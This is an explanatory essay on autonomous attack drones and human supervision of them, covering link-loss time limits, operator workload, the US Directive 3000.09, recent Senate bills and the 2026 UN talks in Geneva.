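Removing the radio also makes a drone harder to detect. 24 Kanal's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ* quotes Beskrestnov's warning that drone detectors no longer protect people, because they cannot pick up a drone that sends no signal. Removing the radio can also keep the crew farther from danger. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week.

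### What is left for the operator to watch

If all six drones lose contact at two in the morning, the operator in the truck sees six grey tiles and the drones' last reported positions. Breaks, eye trackers and comparisons between camera and map help only when information is reaching the screen. Even an alert operator cannot influence the drones without contact.

Once a drone loses contact, the first two of Sheridan's five supervisory jobs, planning and instructing, are already finished, and monitoring and intervening are impossible. The fifth, learning from the mission, is difficult because these weapons may leave no operator logs or video, as Small Wars Journal notes. The Ukrainians, not the side that launched the Molniyas, read the best record of the drones' instructions, which came from drones that failed to explode.

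The operator can still try to restore the link and warn anyone the drones might reach. To do that, the operator needs to know how far the drones could have gone, which depends on limits set before launch.

### Area, time, target type and abort rules

Suppose drone four flies at 40 metres a second and reports its position every 30 seconds. Its mission file lets it attack for two minutes after it loses the link, and then it must stop. At worst, the link fails just before a report is due, so the last known position is already 30 seconds old. When the permission to attack runs out, the drone can be at most this far from that position:

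40 × (30 + 120) = 6,000 metres

A circle with a radius of 6 kilometres covers π × 6², or about 113 square kilometres.

| Time allowed after link loss | Greatest distance | Area where an error could occur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 3.6 km | 41 km² |
| 2 minutes | 6 km | 113 km² |
| 5 minutes | 13.2 km | 547 km² |
| 10 minutes | 25.2 km | 1,995 km² |

The area grows with the square of the distance, so increasing the time from two minutes to ten makes it nearly 18 times as large. A tailwind of 10 metres a second would enlarge the two-minute circle to 177 square kilometres.

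Drone four's search area is only 4 square kilometres, and the drone will stay inside it if its navigation works. The larger circle shows where the drone could attack if its navigation fails or false signals mislead it. Even then, the time limit holds unless the drone sets its clock by satellite.

A short limit also makes the commander's information less likely to be out of date when the drone attacks. A car doing 54 kilometres an hour crosses the 2-kilometre search square in a little over two minutes. After ten minutes, the traffic there may be entirely different from what the commander saw when approving the attack. However, a short limit restricts how far the drone can fly into a jammed zone. With a two-minute limit, it would have to abort less than halfway to a target 10 kilometres inside.

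Limits on target type are harder to write. Kokhanovskyy described his drones as killing everything they saw, so the choice of area provided nearly all the protection for anyone else. Such drones are less dangerous on a strip of front that civilians have left than in a city, but they could still kill a friendly patrol there. A narrower target description can still cover the wrong things. Beskrestnov says the Russian drones can look for warehouses by their shape and the lorries parked outside, a description that would fit a food depot as well as an army store.

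An abort rule can cover only what the drone can detect, such as an expired time limit, a nearby boundary or a disagreement between two of its sensors. The drone cannot detect that a ceasefire has begun or that the commander has just heard about refugees on the road.

### More targets than people can review

Even when the link works, people may not have time to use it. The Cipher Brief describes Avengers, a Ukrainian system that searches drone and camera feeds and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still confirm the targets and decide what to fire at them, but the article raises the question of when exhausted staff start approving whatever the system finds, so that their confirmation is no longer a real check.

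Twelve thousand targets a week is about 71 an hour, day and night. One person could not review them properly, but 25 people working 40 hours a week could give each target five minutes, and a country at war could find that many. Reviewing targets in time is harder, because they arrive in bursts and may move before anyone gets to them. The Cipher Brief gives no figures for how often Ukrainian reviewers approve targets without checking, so the risk it warns of is plausible but unmeasured.

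Air defence leaves much less time for human decisions. The Cipher Brief says Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception, and argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could cost more lives. Other interceptors still require approval. RBC-Ukraine says an operator will give the final command for each interception in ALITA, a planned battery of 64 interceptors with a crew of two. If 20 drones arrived within two minutes and the crew split them equally, each member would have 12 seconds per decision, slightly less than a Patriot operator gets in automatic mode.

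### Military necessity and the last check

Some argue that these drones are necessary because war no longer allows constant supervision. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, and Isaac Flanagan wrote in March 2026 that commanders cannot count on continuous human control because of jamming and air defences, La Tercera reports. If a force insists on a live link, its attacks will fail whenever the enemy jams the link, and it will lose operators who have to work near the front. These losses are harder for Ukraine to bear than for most countries because it is short of soldiers.

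This is a good argument for weapons that can finish an attack without a link, but a weaker one for weapons that choose the target, because a drone that locks on to a target its pilot has already picked also survives jamming in the last seconds. Satellite links and fibre-optic cables keep the pilot involved for longer, though both have weaknesses. Danylo Polozhukhno, a Ukrainian major in a drone unit, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control. According to Glavcom, Anthony King of the University of Exeter thinks human control is still more effective as well as more ethical. However, Russia's growing use of the Molniyas is evidence that they have some effect, since an army would be unlikely to keep launching dozens a day otherwise.

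Opponents argue that the operator is the last person who can stop a mistaken attack. Supporters can reply that operators are often poor at catching the machine's errors, and the Patriot crews and the students who followed a faulty cockpit computer give them some support. But the operator can also send the drone new information over the link. Even an operator who is mediocre at spotting a misidentified truck can pass on an order to stop, and better recognition software will not replace that.

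Autonomy after link loss is therefore easier to justify when little can change before the weapon strikes, as in a two-minute attack on a warship in open sea, than during a long search over roads that civilians use. Interceptors are a special case because they attack other drones in the air, but falling debris can still endanger people on the ground.

### Advance control directives

If the important decisions have to be made before launch, someone needs to make them carefully and take responsibility for them. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients record what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. A commander would likewise authorise a weapon's actions in advance, with time to think and consult experts.

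Devitt wants the decision makers to earn that authority by working with the weapon in development, exercises and simulation. The simulation would run at a speed people can follow. It would slow down a defence that reacts in milliseconds so that they could examine each decision, and shorten an undersea patrol from weeks to minutes. For swarms, they would see the results of many fast runs. Devitt treats the finished directive as a contract. If something went wrong, investigators could compare it with what the weapon did.

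Simulation can support such a directive but not guarantee it. Even if the simulation were perfectly realistic, a drone that made no wrong attacks in 300 simulated missions could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as 1 in 100. At 30 flights a day, that rate would mean about two wrong attacks a week. The evidence would be weaker still if the weapon kept learning after the tests.

Devitt offers a method but no specific limits, and acknowledges that autonomous systems may not be predictable enough for it. Other writers suggest what such instructions might cover. The Cipher Brief recommends a short written statement for each type of mission, setting out whether people are in, on or out of the loop, why, and what risks the force is accepting. Small Wars Journal calls for the Pentagon to spell out when commanders may and may not take people out of the loop. Either document would bind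 the people who launch a drone, but binding the drone itself would require putting its limits in a signed file that a separate onboard monitor enforces.

The medical comparison has a weakness because a commander, unlike a patient, is deciding what happens to other people. A doctor at the bedside can also see when a directive does not fit what has happened. Once drone four loses its link, nobody can make that check, and the commander cannot withdraw the permission to attack. The best available substitute is to make that permission expire quickly, so that the commander has to decide again, with newer information, before sending another drone.

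## What the rules require: the US directive and the UN talks

A time limit on a drone's permission to attack is close to what US policy already requires. The US Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers autonomous weapons from design to use in combat. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, calls the 2023 version its first major update (*NOTEWORTHY*, 2023).

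The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can do that by deciding to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets. The directive does not require a human to approve every attack, although people often think it does.

### Which weapons need approval

Whether the six drones are semi-autonomous or autonomous weapons depends on who picks the target. If each drone waits for the operator to select a particular vehicle or column of tanks, it is semi-autonomous. If the operator tells it to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a selected group. Three senior officials must then approve it before formal development and again before it enters service. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need. Congress has since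 legislated on notification of such waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (AGORA).

Some defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them and they fire at equipment rather than people. Patriot's automatic mode against missiles seems to qualify. A weapon counts as operator-supervised if its design lets operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

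This exemption makes sense only if the operator can intervene in practice. Suppose an operator looks at each drone once a minute, takes 20 seconds to decide that something is wrong and needs 5 more to send an abort order. In the worst case, the order goes out 85 seconds after the problem starts, and a drone flying at 40 metres a second has covered 3.4 kilometres by then. Testers could easily measure this delay with real crews late in a watch, but the directive does not require them to.

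### Judgment, displays and training

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never been clearly defined, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Before a weapon enters service, however, reviewers must verify that its displays, procedures and training have been shown to allow such judgment. Testers could give crews wrong recommendations, such as a farm trailer labelled as a rocket launcher, and count how many they reject. This would be much stronger evidence than showing only that the abort button works.

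The display must be "readily understandable to trained operators", give transparent feedback on the system's status, and make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the machine will take. A freeze test could check this by having operators name the drones that might attack in the next minute. Clear feedback can still be false, as when a spoofed drone reports that it is on its planned line. Another clause requires data sources that relevant staff can audit and explain. Showing the source of each position on the display would help the operator, but the clause does not require this during a mission.

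The armed services must also certify that operators have had training and ensure that operators and commanders understand a weapon's limits, including when an enemy interferes with it. A certificate can record that someone attended a course without showing what they learned. Results from exercises with unexpected faults, repeated after each major software update, would be much better evidence of what they understand. The directive requires the services to review their training periodically but sets no interval for retesting the people who took it.

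### Time, area, tampering and lost links

A weapon must also keep to the time and area that its commander and operator intend for each attack, or else break off or seek operator input. To show compliance, a programme could produce the commander's written order, the signed mission file and flight records in which the drone turned back at the boundary. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" but gives no number. Demonstrating with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one mission in 1,000 goes wrong would take about 3,000 trials with no failures. Even then, the rule works only if the drone can detect that it has left its area, and it may not be able to if its navigation signals are spoofed.

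The 2012 directive guarded against "loss of control" of a weapon to unauthorised parties. The 2023 text refers to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system". The newer wording is broader and better suited to spoofing, which can mislead a drone without anyone taking it over. The directive requires developers to build in protection against tampering and put the weapon through repeated cyber tests. The best evidence would be a red-team report that records what the operators noticed as well as what the attackers achieved, but the directive does not require such a record.

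The 2023 directive is weaker on lost communications than the 2012 version. Under the 2012 version, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle lost its link, it could not select targets that an operator had not already chosen. The 2023 version omits this rule and mentions degraded communications only in its definition of "failure", as a possible cause alongside others such as human error, jamming, spoofing and decoys. Developers must reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures, but under the definition this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

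A drone that keeps hunting for targets after it loses contact can therefore comply if the senior officials have approved it as an autonomous weapon and it stays within the intended time and area. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons would not cover it, because hunting without an operator is an autonomous mode. Testers could check the behaviour by cutting the link at difficult moments, such as just after the drone has turned towards a possible target.

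### No test of the supervisor

The directive does not require anyone to measure an operator's alertness or awareness. It does not limit the length of a watch or the number of weapons per operator, and it does not require the commander to check whether the operator is tired. Its definition of failure includes "faulty human-machine interaction", so a strict reviewer could argue that an operator who has stopped watching is a foreseeable failure and that developers must test for it. But the problem could also be ignored by a more lenient reviewer without breaking any rule.

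The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot tell which kind of reviewer it has. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

The directive also does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so it would probably not cover the chatbot behind the false report about the Chinese ship. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That change would apply the drone's testing rules to more of the software that produces what a commander sees.

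### The ordered rewrite and the Senate bills

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how the little-known directive became central to an argument in Washington about safeguards.

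The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can control. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. A careful drafter could turn that definition into a requirement to test supervisors. Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a hurried revision might instead shorten testing or reduce the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment, and he asked the defence secretary in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the resulting risks (Gallego, 2026).

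In the same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee put its own rules into the draft of the annual defence bill. They largely follow the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which would require staff to "consistently monitor" AI-enabled autonomous weapons. The Coons-Reed bill also tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" by sorting weapons into Level 1, which pose little danger if they fail, and Level 2, which pose more. However, it does not specify how much human judgment either level needs. It also exempts operator-supervised defensive weapons from the monitoring duty, including the kind involved in the 2003 shootdowns.

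The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Mark Kelly, comes closer to measuring people. It would require:

- regular tests of operators' skill, though in identifying targets by hand rather than in supervising;
- training without GPS or reliable communications, and retraining after software updates;
- a way for operators to report bad displays without fear of punishment;
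- public benchmarks for "human-machine team performance" within 18 months;
- a record of near misses, including cases where a weapon selected the wrong target but did not attack it.

Those benchmarks could include how often an operator notices a straying drone in the fourth hour of a watch. However, several of Kelly's design rules apply only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that a drone with no radio need not let anyone intervene, because its design makes intervention impossible. The bill also relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to certify weapons, and the Arms Control Association reports that the latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

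Kelly got much of this into the committee's draft. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that the amendment would effectively override the president's rewrite if it became law. In mid-November, with Democrats about to take over both chambers, the defence bill's future was still uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

### Two stricter standards, applied to six drones

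Campaigners want a standard called "meaningful human control", a phrase the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Article 36 argued that an operator and the people planning an attack need "adequate contextual information" about the target area, and should know why the system suggested a particular target, what the mission is for and what effects the weapon will have. A person must then take a positive action to start the attack, and someone must be accountable for the result.

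The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts, asks for more. It says a commander or operator must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area when starting a specific attack. They must also be able to notice and react to changes, take an active mental part in the attack, have time to think about the target and its surroundings, and be able to call off the attack quickly.

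The operator in the truck sees one camera picture at a time. If they divide their time equally among the six drones, the chance that they are watching a given drone when it decides to attack is one in six. The three standards would treat the drones like this:

| How the drones work | US directive | Article 36 | ICRAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each waits for approval of a particular target | Allowed without senior review | Probably met, if the operator sees the target, its surroundings and the reason for choosing it | Met only if the operator has time to study every target |
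| Each attacks unless the operator stops it | Allowed after senior review | Depends on whether launching the drone counts as starting the attack | Not met when the operator is watching another drone |
| Each hunts with no link | Allowed after senior review | Same doubt, with older information | Not met, because nobody can react to changes or stop it |

What Article 36's standard requires depends heavily on the meaning of "attack". If an attack is a single strike, a person has to start each strike. If it can be a whole mission against several vehicles, the commander may have started it an hour before a given strike, on information that has since gone out of date.

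ICRAC's standard is clearer, but nobody could meet it literally. Commanders of ordinary infantry don't have full awareness of a target area either. If "full" means everything a reasonable person would need to know, the standard is workable but much closer to "adequate". ICRAC's other demands are easier to test. Waiting drones could meet them if few targets appeared at once. If three drones found targets in the same minute and the operator needed a minute for each, the last drone's picture would be up to three minutes old, and the operator would have to look again.

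The US prefers "judgment" to "control" because it sees the purpose of human involvement as carrying out the commander's intentions. A guided missile may do that better than an unguided bomb, even if the pilot cannot steer it. This is a fair point about accuracy, but a weapon can also carry out an intention that the commander would have changed after seeing the target area.

### The talks in Geneva

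Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main states that have repeatedly blocked proposals to negotiate a binding treaty.

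Support for action is much wider in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, and 15 countries abstained. In October 2026, a committee of the Assembly approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

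The five-day Geneva conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules to preserve human control and accountability. The US and Russia opposed a binding agreement. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate" and that the conference settled on "develop", though other reports give the word as "elaborate".

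Under the compromise, government experts have two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC called the compromise a missed opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. In CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

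The experts at the UN talks have not yet agreed on what people must do. A draft they discussed in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined "judgement", the term in the US directive, with "control", the term campaigners use. Almost every state can accept that phrase because each can decide for itself what the context requires, but the operator in the truck could not use it to work out whether six drones are too many.

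China has supported a ban only on a very narrow class of weapons. In a 2018 paper, it described them as lethal, free of human control throughout the task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways people do not expect. A drone that has no radio, runs fixed software, and attacks a listed type of target would probably fall outside that description.

In 2026, Britain debated whether to loosen its requirement that people choose targets. Its 2022 policy already allowed some flexibility, because the "context-appropriate human involvement" it required could mean real-time supervision or limits set beforehand. For Britain's planned drone swarms, the practical choice is whether a person selects each target vehicle or only an area and a type of vehicle. The second option is much easier for one operator to manage, but it relies on the software to distinguish a rocket launcher from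 a farm trailer.

### Spreading judgment across several people

A US Naval War College series argues that, because operators' attention is limited, designers, commanders and operators should share judgment about the use of force instead of leaving it mainly to the person at the screen. Designers can decide which targets the software may recognise, and commanders can choose where, when and in what mode the weapon operates. The operator then has fewer and simpler decisions to make in the last seconds before an attack.

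The Patriot shootdowns support this, because the crews had little time to correct mistakes that had developed over years. The US directive also divides the work this way, with separate duties for test officials, the armed services, regional commanders and operators.

The objection is that when several people share responsibility, each may leave it to the others. A designer may count on the operator to catch errors, the operator may trust the target because a commander approved the mission, and the commander may trust the weapon because it passed its tests. Suppose three people check for errors and their misses are independent. If each misses one error in ten, 1 in 1,000 gets past all three. If each misses half because they rely on the others, 125 in 1,000 do.

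The objection also has a moral side. After the 2003 shootdowns, investigators could point to software, training, procedures and orders, and relatives of the dead airmen could reasonably ask who had been in charge. A designer who finished work five years before an attack also cannot judge whether refugees are on the road when it happens.

Spreading the work is still sensible, but the force has to assign each decision to a named person before launch. The commander who orders the mission should answer for the choice to use that weapon in that place, even if a designer answers for faulty software. The commander could refuse to launch if nobody had tested the weapon in similar conditions or if the operator had been awake for 20 hours. Without that power, the commander would take the blame for other people's decisions.

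### Supervision at machine speed

Some military planners doubt that human supervision will remain possible in any form. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine foresees AI starting actions while people monitor, and warns that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

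The planners' case is strongest for defense against incoming missiles, where people have only seconds for each decision. It is weaker for drones searching a road, where a target may stay in view for minutes and waiting is usually less risky.

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that human judgment is indispensable in close ground combat. He authorised fire after snipers, a machine-gun team and radio intercepts all indicated that enemy fighters were approaching, but the soldiers shot at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on open ocean, but not on a street where a figure at a window could be hanging out washing or aiming a rifle.

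The story is an odd defence of human judgment, since an experienced and attentive commander made the mistake. Ramos concedes that software which flagged contradictions might have helped. The story better supports the narrower claim that a person should decide and software should check for evidence against the decision. Ramos also told a superior at once whose decision it had been, which no weapon can do.

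The Coons-Reed bill contains a way to test this disagreement. It would allow a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the defence secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. Testers could compare the two by running the same missions with and without an operator. If supervised drones attacked the wrong target in 2 per cent of engagements and unsupervised ones in 1 per cent, testers would need about 2,300 engagements of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

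The conditions of the trial could decide its result. Fresh operators on one-hour shifts would make supervision look better than it is on a real night watch. Missions where nothing changed after launch would favour the unsupervised drones, because operators would have no new information to act on. A fair trial would need tired operators, false navigation signals and refugees who arrive on the road after the commander has approved the mission.
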